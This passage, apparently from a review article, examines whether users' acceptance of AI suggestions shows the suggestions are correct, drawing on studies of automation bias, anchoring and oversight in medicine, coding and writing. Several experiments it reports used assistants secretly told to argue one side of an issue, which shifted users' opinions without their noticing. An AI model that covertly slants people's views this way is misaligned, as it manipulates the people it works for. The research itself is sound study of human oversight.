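The researchers couldn't release these notes, so they tested the risk on public hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. A larger model then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's summary. Training the small models on all the edits made their summaries more like the clinicians', but also added unsupported content. When the researchers removed unsupported edits and matters of personal style before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records.

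This filter deals with edits that are misleading as training examples, but not with errors that a clinician missed. In a real log, those errors would stay in the final note, and a model trained on that note would learn to repeat them. Edits can therefore be better evidence than acceptances of what people noticed, but not of what they overlooked.

### Rewarding speed instead of acceptance

A developer can also stop rewarding acceptance and reward something that the assistant is supposed to improve. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tried this with typing speed. Their system gets a reward for the typing time a suggestion saves, minus the time the user spends looking at it:

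- No suggestion: 0
- Accepted suggestion: length − reading cost × length − fixed cost
- Ignored suggestion: −reading cost × length − fixed cost

The researchers measured time in units of how long it takes to write one character. They initially set the reading time at 40/521 per character and added a fixed 60/521 per suggestion. With those values, a five-letter suggestion saves about 4.5 units if the user accepts it and wastes about 0.5 if the user ignores it, so showing it is worthwhile whenever the chance of acceptance is above roughly 10%.

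To measure how much suggestions actually slow typing, the researchers had nine people type 42 sentences with and without them. Looking at a suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds if it matched what the person was typing, and by about 50 milliseconds if it didn't. The suggestion's length made no significant difference. When the researchers put these small delays into their simulation, showing a suggestion every time gave the fastest typing of the simple display rules. But people don't like constant suggestions, and earlier research had found that they often like having suggestions even when these slow them down. Chitnis and colleagues therefore advise against pursuing speed alone.

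Speed is also a poor substitute for correctness. The formula still gives the full reward for every accepted suggestion, including a wrong one, and has no penalty for time spent fixing the mistake later. This wasn't a problem in the simulations because the user had a target sentence and accepted only suggestions that matched it. Ordinary writing has no such target, and someone who quickly accepts the wrong word also types faster. An outcome that doesn't depend on the user's reaction, such as passing tests, would be a better sign of correctness.

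### What a perfect correction recovers

Suppose a developer could correct for everything that keeps people from looking at a suggestion or makes them trust it too much. The corrected acceptance rate would then show what people would choose if they paid full attention. In web search, that is close to what the developer wants to know, because a result is relevant if it helps the person searching.

But searchers have to decide whether to click before they see the page, so they can judge only its description. In the second phase of the eye-tracking study, preferences inferred from the students' clicks matched the judges' ranking of the descriptions 83.1% of the time, but their ranking of the web pages only 78.2% of the time.

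With AI suggestions, the gap between what people can see and what is true may be much larger. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are correct, five have errors that an attentive user would notice and five have errors that the user couldn't recognise. A fully attentive user accepts 95, so correcting for attention gives an accuracy estimate of 95% when the true figure is 90%, and more data won't close the gap. The subtract-and-divide formula could close it only if an independent test or audit showed how often users accept wrong suggestions, including those with errors they can't recognise.

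The size of the gap depends on the task. It may be close to zero for the tone of an email, since the sender knows best how they want to sound. For a wrong lab value in a hospital summary, the gap depends on whether the clinician remembers the right value or opens the patient's record to check.

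## The case that acceptance mostly reflects how people check

The correction methods treat checking as one more rate to estimate. A more sceptical group of researchers think it accounts for most of what an acceptance log contains. A person who means to keep only correct suggestions will reject a wrong one only if they check it and the check reveals the error. If they accept every correct suggestion, then:

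share of wrong suggestions accepted = 1 − (share of wrong suggestions checked × share of errors that a check reveals)

Suppose an assistant is equally accurate for three programmers, who accept every correct suggestion and whose checks each reveal 80% of errors. The programmer who checks everything accepts 20% of wrong suggestions, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 1 / 0.2, or 5. The one who checks half of them accepts 60% of the wrong ones, for a ratio of 1.67. The one who checks nothing accepts all the wrong ones, for a ratio of 1.

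Sceptics doubt that people check at a steady rate that a developer could measure once and correct for. Copilot's acceptance rate varied with the hour and the day, even though one fixed model wrote the suggestions. Sceptics expect checking to change with workload, the stakes, how visible the errors are and, most awkwardly, how good the assistant is. Much of their evidence comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines and has examined this problem in aircraft cockpits.

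### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount other information, including one's own judgement. The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who studied it in the 1990s, distinguished commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out.

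*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on simulated flights. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. The experimenter warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

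On average, students followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (65%) and responded correctly on 83.03 of the 88 events where the aid was right (94%). If each correct response counts as following the instruction, students were about 1.4 times as likely to follow a right instruction as a wrong one. Overall, 93.6% of the aid's instructions were right, compared with 95.5% of those students followed. A student's decision to follow an instruction was therefore very weak evidence that it was correct, even though the right answer was on the same screen.

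The students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. People who show automation bias can still benefit from an aid, even though they are poor judges of when it is wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both problems and explained them through attention. They found that people monitor automation too little when they are also doing manual tasks that compete with it for their attention. That describes Skitka's students, who could not look at a gauge without taking their eyes off the target. A programmer holding a half-finished function in mind is in a similar position when an inline suggestion appears.

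A person can also follow wrong advice after looking at the evidence against it. They may see a conflicting gauge but trust the machine more, or look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. An analyst who knows only the share of wrong suggestions accepted can work out the product of the two rates in the formula above, but not either rate separately. That share may be the same for an assistant whose users rarely check and one whose users check carefully but can't see the errors.

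### Why it can be reasonable not to check

Accepting a suggestion after a quick look isn't always careless, because checking takes time and most suggestions from a good assistant are fine. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and other organisms generally "satisfice", which means they take an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. A programmer who satisfices may accept a completion because it resembles the surrounding code, but a wrong completion can resemble it too.

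A simple calculation shows when a more careful look is worth the effort. A person who wants to save time should check a suggestion when:

chance of an error × chance that a check finds it × loss if the error stays in > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80% of errors, and each error left in the work wastes 20 minutes later. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves only 0.8 minutes and isn't worth making. At an error rate of 6.25%, a check saves exactly as much time as it takes.

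| Invented figures, per 100 suggestions | Wrong 10% of the time, user checks | Wrong 5% of the time, user still checks | Wrong 5% of the time, user stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent checking | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Errors left in the work | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Minutes lost to those errors | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Total minutes lost | 140 | 120 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 5 | 1 |
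| Probability that an accepted suggestion is correct | 97.8% | 99.0% | 95.0% |

The user of the better assistant is right to stop checking, since doing so saves 20 minutes per 100 suggestions. But the work now contains five errors, compared with two when using the worse assistant. The assistant's improvement has also made acceptance weaker evidence that a suggestion was correct.

This is a problem for A/B tests, which rely on users treating both versions alike. They probably do in the first days of a test, when the new version would have a higher acceptance rate (96% against 92%) and leave fewer errors. Over the following months, users learn that they can trust the new version and stop checking its suggestions. Its acceptance rate then rises to 100%, which looks like a further improvement, but the number of errors left in the work rises from one to five.

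The calculation also depends on who loses time to a mistake. If a colleague loses 15 of the 20 minutes, the user loses five, and checking saves the user time only when the assistant is wrong more than 25% of the time. A programmer whose code someone else will maintain, or a manager who approves a report that someone else will act on, may have little personal reason to look closely. If so, their acceptances show that checking wasn't worth their time.

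Some failures to check are less sensible. The calculation assumes that people know roughly how often the assistant is wrong, but the students in Skitka's study misjudged this. They thought 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were. That should have made them more careful, yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. However, they had little to lose, because they took part for course credit and no real aircraft was at risk.

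Asking people to check may not help much either. In a second experiment, 144 students flew similar simulations alone or in pairs. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor having a second crew member changed how many wrong instructions they followed. Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no reliable effect. But students whose training explained what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, though they missed just as many unannounced events. So a company that adds a "please review" notice to its assistant can't assume that an acceptance is stronger evidence than before.

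### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Students in a simulator are not experts, and professionals might do better in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI system. The system was simulated, which let the researchers control when it was wrong. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

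Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and five were very experienced, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job.

The inexperienced radiologists gave the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

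These figures set a lower limit on each group's likelihood ratio. Someone who gives the right category when the suggestion is correct has in effect accepted it, so the inexperienced group accepted 79.7% of correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the group still gave the right category 19.8% of the time, so it accepted at most 80.2% of wrong suggestions. The ratio is therefore at least 79.7 / 80.2, or about 1.0. The same calculation gives at least 1.1 for the moderately experienced group and at least 1.5 for the very experienced one.

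The true ratios are probably higher, since a radiologist who got a mammogram wrong may have chosen a third category instead of the suggested one. Radiologists did not follow correct suggestions about 20% of the time. If they also chose a third category in 20% of the cases with wrong suggestions, the ratio would be 1.3 for inexperienced radiologists and 2.4 for very experienced ones.

If the ratios are at their lower limits, a log of acceptances provides little evidence that the suggestions were correct. In the main part of the experiment, 70% of the 40 suggestions were correct. Agreement from an inexperienced radiologist would leave the probability that a suggestion was correct at about 70%, and agreement from a very experienced one would raise it to 78%.

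The inexperienced group was also more likely than the others to follow wrong suggestions that put the category too high. Junior doctors may fear missing a cancer more than ordering an unnecessary test, which could explain Dratsch and colleagues' result, but the experiment didn't test this.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these percentages to hospitals. The simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and a radiologist's mistake harmed no patient. It is hard to say which way these differences skew the likelihood ratio, because real consequences should make people check more carefully, but rarer errors give them less reason to. The comparison is also only between correct and wrong AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread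 without AI.

An experiment on brain scans comes closer to showing that. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans both with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, and the AI sometimes marked harmless variations in anatomy as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called these cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with the false marks on screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but differences in scan difficulty can't explain the shift here, because the readers saw the same scans both ways.

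### Clinicians labelling medical notes

The results in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) look much better for acceptance. The participants were four medical school graduates and 14 third- or fourth-year medical students. They marked every medical concept in sections of hospital notes and matched each one to a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. The notes were full of shorthand such as "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

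In the first stage, the clinicians themselves highlighted the words, and most then saw a list of 10 possible labels. They could pick one or search for another. They searched 17% of the time when the right label was on the list and 82% to 85% of the time when the algorithm had failed to find it, so they usually noticed when it was missing.

The researchers also removed the right label from some lists where the algorithm had found it, in cases where a clinician would have expected the software to succeed. Those clinicians now searched 73% of the time, and found both the right words and the right label in 53% of these cases, compared with 76% for the other groups. They had learned where the software tended to fail and checked most in those places. This habit is efficient as long as the software keeps failing in the same places, which a new version may not do.

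In the second stage, most participants saw notes that the software had already partly labelled, and could accept each label with one click. About 15% of the labels were wrong, and these were the algorithm's real mistakes rather than ones the researchers had invented. The clinicians accepted more than 99% of the fully correct labels, and the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong ones unchanged. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.99 / 0.17, or nearly 6.

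If 85% of the labels are correct, a ratio of 6 means that an accepted label is correct about 97% of the time. Acceptance is useful evidence here, because a developer who trained a model on only the accepted labels would pass on far fewer of the algorithm's mistakes than one who used all of its output.

Individual clinicians differed widely from the median. One accepted only 8% of the wrong labels, for a ratio of about 12, and another accepted 58%, for a ratio of about 1.7. Skill didn't explain the difference. In the first stage, the clinician who later accepted 58% had scored above average for their group, and the one who accepted 8% had scored below average. A company that weighted acceptances by each user's ability at the job would have given more weight to the clinician who accepted more of the wrong labels.

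The type of mistake mattered too. One group also saw suggestions where the software had highlighted words that shouldn't have been labelled, such as "sister". They kept 33% of these on average, which lowers the ratio to about 3. Most people accepted certain wrong labels. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", a psychological term for mental perseverance, and 10 clinicians accepted it. The screen showed that the label belonged to the wrong category, and another click would have shown the definition.

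For some participants, the researchers used a small icon to flag labels that the algorithm was less sure of. The flagged labels were right 70% of the time and the others 90%, but the flags made no noticeable difference to what people accepted. RSNA lists showing the system's confidence as one possible safeguard against automation bias. This experiment suggests that a small icon won't be enough, though a more prominent warning might work better.

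### Why one ratio is near 1 and another near 6

| Group and what they accepted | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's simulator, instructions | 94% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | at most 80.2% | at least 1.0 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | at most 75.2% | at least 1.1 |
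| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | at most 54.5% | at least 1.5 |
| Levy and colleagues, labels, median clinician | over 99% | 17% | about 6 |
| Levy and colleagues, labels, most trusting clinician | over 99% | 58% | about 1.7 |
| Levy and colleagues, wrongly highlighted words | over 99% | 33% | about 3 |

Part of the gap comes from how easily people can see a mistake. A clinician can compare a label with the sentence it describes, and many wrong labels look odd straight away, but a radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS category has to read the mammogram again. Sánchez hypothesizes that doctors can easily inspect a spot that software marks on an image, but that checking a conclusion it offers takes much the same reasoning as reaching that conclusion independently. This would explain why AI can also work well in mammography. In a large Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found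 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists.

Expertise also helps. It gives people knowledge to check a suggestion against, which is probably why very experienced readers held up better with both mammograms and brain scans. But it doesn't ensure that they use that knowledge. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Among Levy and colleagues' participants, who had similar training, accuracy at the task wasn't clearly linked to how many wrong labels they accepted. A senior engineer may therefore catch errors that a beginner couldn't recognise, but still accept many others that the engineer could have caught.

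The experiments also trained people differently. The radiologists began with 10 correct suggestions in a row, which taught them to trust the software. The clinicians practised on examples with about as many mistakes as the real task and got feedback on every answer, so they learned how the software went wrong. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from this training and how much from the task.

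These results partly support the sceptics. The likelihood ratio varies from around 1 to about 12, and much of that variation comes from people and circumstances that an acceptance log doesn't record. But acceptance also depends on whether the suggestion is correct, since the median clinician accepted correct labels almost six times as often as wrong ones. How people check determines how strongly correctness affects acceptance, and in some settings the effect is large.

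### What people leave out when the assistant leaves it out

Omissions are harder to notice than visible errors because the user has to think of what is missing. For example, a drafted reply might ignore one of the questions in the original email, or a block of code might have no step for handling an empty file. A user who leaves the draft unedited accepts these gaps, even without having noticed them.

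Levy and colleagues measured how often clinicians marked concepts that the software had skipped in the notes. It skipped about a quarter of the concepts, mostly the harder ones. Clinicians who worked without suggestions marked a median of 74% of the skipped concepts, compared with 58% for those who had suggestions. The difference was larger for compound terms. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did.

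The clinicians with suggestions also did worse than they had on comparable terms in the first stage. Their share fell by an average of 12 percentage points, while that of the clinicians without suggestions rose by four. They didn't notice, and in the exit survey they all said that the suggestions had made it easier to find what was left. One person whose share had dropped from 63% to 37% reported double-checking for anything unmarked. Asking users is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether they reviewed a draft properly.

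Leaving a concept unmarked also has a likelihood ratio. The clinicians with suggestions left 42% of the skipped concepts unmarked, so even if they never marked anything that should have been left alone, the ratio would be at most 1 / 0.42, or 2.4. For clinicians without suggestions, who left 26% unmarked, the limit is 3.8. The suggestions saved some work on the easy concepts but made it less informative when a clinician left a hard one unmarked.

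The same pattern appears in mammography. Sánchez describes a study in which 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Where the AI missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers unaided but only 39% with the AI. With the AI, a decision to leave such a case alone therefore has a ratio of at most 1.6 as evidence that there was no cancer, down from at most 3.4. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that the problem is where people direct their attention.

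### Doctors using language models

Most of these experiments used systems that gave a category, a mark or a short label. A language model can give a full explanation, which may help a reader find mistakes or may just make the answer more convincing. Sánchez found only one randomised trial on whether access to a language model improves doctors' reasoning on complex cases. Fifty doctors worked through written cases with their usual resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

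The doctors therefore gained little from a model that outperformed them. They may have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression, or asked questions that drew worse answers from the model. The trial didn't measure which. Dismissing good advice is the opposite of automation bias, but it also lowers the likelihood ratio.

Another trial tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One group saw model suggestions with deliberate, clinically serious errors in three of the six cases, while the other group saw the suggestions unaltered. The doctors who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The course therefore didn't fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

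As Sánchez describes them, neither trial reports separately how often doctors accepted correct suggestions and how often they accepted wrong ones, so neither can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the difficulty of judging advice from any source that is usually right.

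### Programmers who read everything, and programmers who approve everything

Some programmers check AI output closely. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed or barred at random for each task. METR's paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. When AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and tasks took them 19% longer.

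The checking calculation predicts this behaviour. The developers would have to deal with any mistakes in their own projects, they knew the code well enough to spot errors, and the AI was often wrong. An acceptance from one of them was probably much better evidence than one from someone in a hurry who didn't know the code. But METR's figures don't show what share of the correct output the developers accepted, or what share of the wrong output, and the clinicians' exit survey gives reason to doubt what people say about their own thoroughness. Coding models have also improved a great deal since early 2025, and the same calculation predicts that people will check better models less.

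Data on coding agents are consistent with that prediction. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before actions such as running a command, but users can approve everything automatically. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users did this in about 20% of sessions and highly experienced users in more than 40%. If a log counted these approvals as acceptances, they would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, like those from the faulty Tab key that Ziegler and colleagues imagined.

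Users who turn on automatic approval may still be paying attention. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. If so, an interruption is deliberate and probably more informative than an approval. The lack of an interruption is harder to interpret, because the user has to notice a problem without being prompted to look for it, and the clinicians and screening readers did badly at that.

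Manual approvals may not be much more informative. In a 2026 article on Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic says that users approve 93% of permission requests, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they catch the bad ones. A user who approves a request is also only allowing an action, not judging whether it is the right way to do the job. They can sensibly let an agent run a test or edit an easily restored file without having any opinion on whether the code is correct.

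## Whether seeing a suggestion changes what people count as right

The correction methods assume that users have their own judgement and compare the suggestion with it. But the suggestion may also change that judgement, so that even someone who looks closely agrees partly because they saw the suggestion first. Psychologists call this anchoring.

### A pull that careful checking may not remove

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65, even though the number carried no information about the answer.

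An anchored person, unlike someone with automation bias, may examine all the information and still end up too close to the starting point. Suppose a pathologist would say, without help, that 30% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, and would accept any figure within 10 points of their own. They should reject an AI figure of 50%. But if seeing that figure moves their own estimate to 40%, the AI's figure is now within 10 points, and they accept it after an honest check. Anchored users may check as often as anyone else but catch fewer errors.

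### Pathologists who estimated twice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both biases in the same experts. They recruited 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

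To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right the first time switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI figure. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the right one after seeing a correct AI figure. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among estimates where the AI was wrong must be higher.

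To measure anchoring, they worked out how much weight each expert's final answer gave to the two earlier figures:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's figure

Someone who first said 30% and then saw an AI figure of 50% would end up close to 40%. Under time pressure, experts' weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and their weight on their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Time pressure didn't change how often a wrong AI figure overturned a correct answer, which happened 19 times with it and 19 times without. But the overturned answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

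More experienced experts relied on the AI less. People felt more confident with the AI than without it, and their assisted estimates tended to be closer to the AI's figure when they felt more confident about them. A user's confidence in an accepted suggestion is therefore weak evidence that they judged it independently.

The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because nobody in the experiment made the second estimate without AI. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the expert's first estimate is 30% and the AI's figure is 50%. Two weeks later, the expert might estimate 40% even without seeing the AI's figure, and the formula would treat this as moving halfway towards the AI. Both of the expert's estimates and the AI's figure partly track the true figure, so the second estimate will often fall between the first estimate and the AI's figure. Some of the 38 overturned answers may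 also have changed for this reason. A group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how many.

### Checking figures without a comparison group

A much larger experiment has a similar gap. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers 10 tables from company reports and asked whether the greenhouse gas figure given with each was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures but presented them as an AI's. The first three were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven, of which four were wrong.

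That result is evidence against the idea that people's first impressions of an assistant determine how they treat it later. It also makes it less certain that the radiologists in the mammography experiment trusted the system because its first 10 suggestions were correct, although the online workers weren't radiologists and had a shorter run of only three tables.

The effort of correcting a figure and workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some workers had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, so the extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who thought well of AI accepted more wrong figures than the sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had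 no clear effect.

Workers caught 82% of wrong figures when the error was something like mixed-up digits, about 77% when the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. In one table the figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing a technical distinction, and 21% of workers judged it correctly. If an assistant's suggestions were all like these hard ones, users would accept 69% of the wrong ones and 21% of the right ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.3, so an acceptance would be evidence that the suggestion was wrong. These figures come from very few tables, but they show that the ratio can fall below 1 when users share a misunderstanding.

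Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether the 69% were following the AI or would have made the same mistake alone. Beck and colleagues say they would have liked a group without suggestions, which is the comparison needed to show anchoring.

### Opinions that follow the assistant

Experiments on writing have included a group that saw no suggestions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that continued their sentences, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The model was GPT-3, which is now very old, but the experiment tested people's reactions more than the model's ability.

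Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its position on social media, whether favourable or critical, as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction.

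Few participants let the assistant write the post for them. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect on the text was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Accepting suggestions also makes writing faster, so writing time is an imperfect measure of care, but haste doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. Most people also didn't notice the assistant's slant. Even when it argued against their own view, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced.

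A newer study by some of the same researchers extends this to issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Its two experiments, published in March 2026, involved more than 2,500 people, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions, and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did little to prevent the shift.

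A log would show those people as users who rejected every suggestion, and an analyst might treat their text as an independent view to compare with the AI's. If the earlier experiment is a guide, people who accept nothing also tend to have disagreed with the AI from the start, so prior agreement can't easily explain their shift.

Nobody can mark an opinion on the death penalty as right or wrong, so these experiments don't measure errors. They matter most for the tasks where acceptance seemed to be the best evidence of correctness, such as judging the tone of an email. If the draft has changed how the sender wants to sound, their approval partly reflects the draft's tone.

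### Doctors who edited a draft reply

Medical advice can be wrong in ways an opinion can't. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) gave six radiation oncologists messages from invented cancer patients. The doctors first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts from GPT-4 to make them fit to send.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts had much the same mix of content as the unedited ones, and were clearly different from the doctors' own replies. The AI drafts gave more general education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination.

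The doctors also agreed with each other more on clinical content when they edited a draft than when they wrote their own replies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own.

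Anchoring is only one possible reason. The doctors may have left harmless advice in because it wasn't worth deleting. The drafts may also have contained good advice that a busy doctor would leave out of a 34-word reply. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing, but the doctors were looking at the drafts when they made that judgement. They also thought that about 7% of the drafts could cause severe harm if sent unchanged.

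Doctors treating real patients may also be less willing to accept AI suggestions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* gives examples from one such trial in which physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. But at a hospital described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words.

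Heavy editing doesn't rule out anchoring. *Editing with AI* (2025) found that doctors mainly adapted drafts to local practice and made them shorter and more conversational. A doctor can make all these changes and still keep a wait-and-see recommendation that they wouldn't have made alone.

### Why a later endorsement may add nothing

A company that doubts its acceptance log might ask users a week later whether the suggestions they accepted were right. If most say yes, how much evidence this adds to the log depends on how often users also endorse the wrong suggestions they accepted.

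In the invented example of the assistant that is right 90% of the time, an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1.58 and raised the probability that a suggestion was correct to 93.4%. If the later endorsement were an independent judgement with the same ratio, the two ratios would multiply to 2.51, and the probability would rise to 95.8%. But if the suggestion has shaped what users believe and they endorse everything they accepted, the endorsement has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 93.4% however many times the company asks.

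Agreement between people is also weak evidence of correctness when they have seen the same suggestion. Two doctors who reach the same advice separately give better evidence than two who edited the same draft, so the rise in kappa from 0.10 to 0.52 doesn't show that the advice improved. Beck and colleagues warn that some studies measure the quality of AI-assisted labels by how often annotators agree, which may overstate quality when the annotators have all seen the same suggestions. An expert audit can also overstate quality if the auditor reads the suggestion before forming a view.

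### Three ways to get an independent judgement

The most direct remedy is to record the person's answer before showing the suggestion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. People changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. They therefore seem to have rarely changed an answer just because they had the chance, though the AI's agreement may also have made them surer.

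People who answer before seeing the suggestion lose most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. A pathologist can give one extra number quickly, but a doctor who writes a full reply before seeing the draft no longer needs the draft. Stating an answer can also make people more reluctant to abandon it, which is why Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinion before the writing task. A developer could reasonably ask for first answers on a small random sample and compare them with the suggestions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI.

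Another option is to show some randomly chosen people no suggestion, as in the social media and note-labelling experiments described earlier. This avoids making anyone do the work twice or commit to an answer before seeing a suggestion. But the people without suggestions lose the benefit of the tool, and the comparison shows only the average effect on the group, not which accepted suggestions a given user would have rejected on their own. In a product that people already use every day, the unaided group may also remember what the assistant usually suggests.

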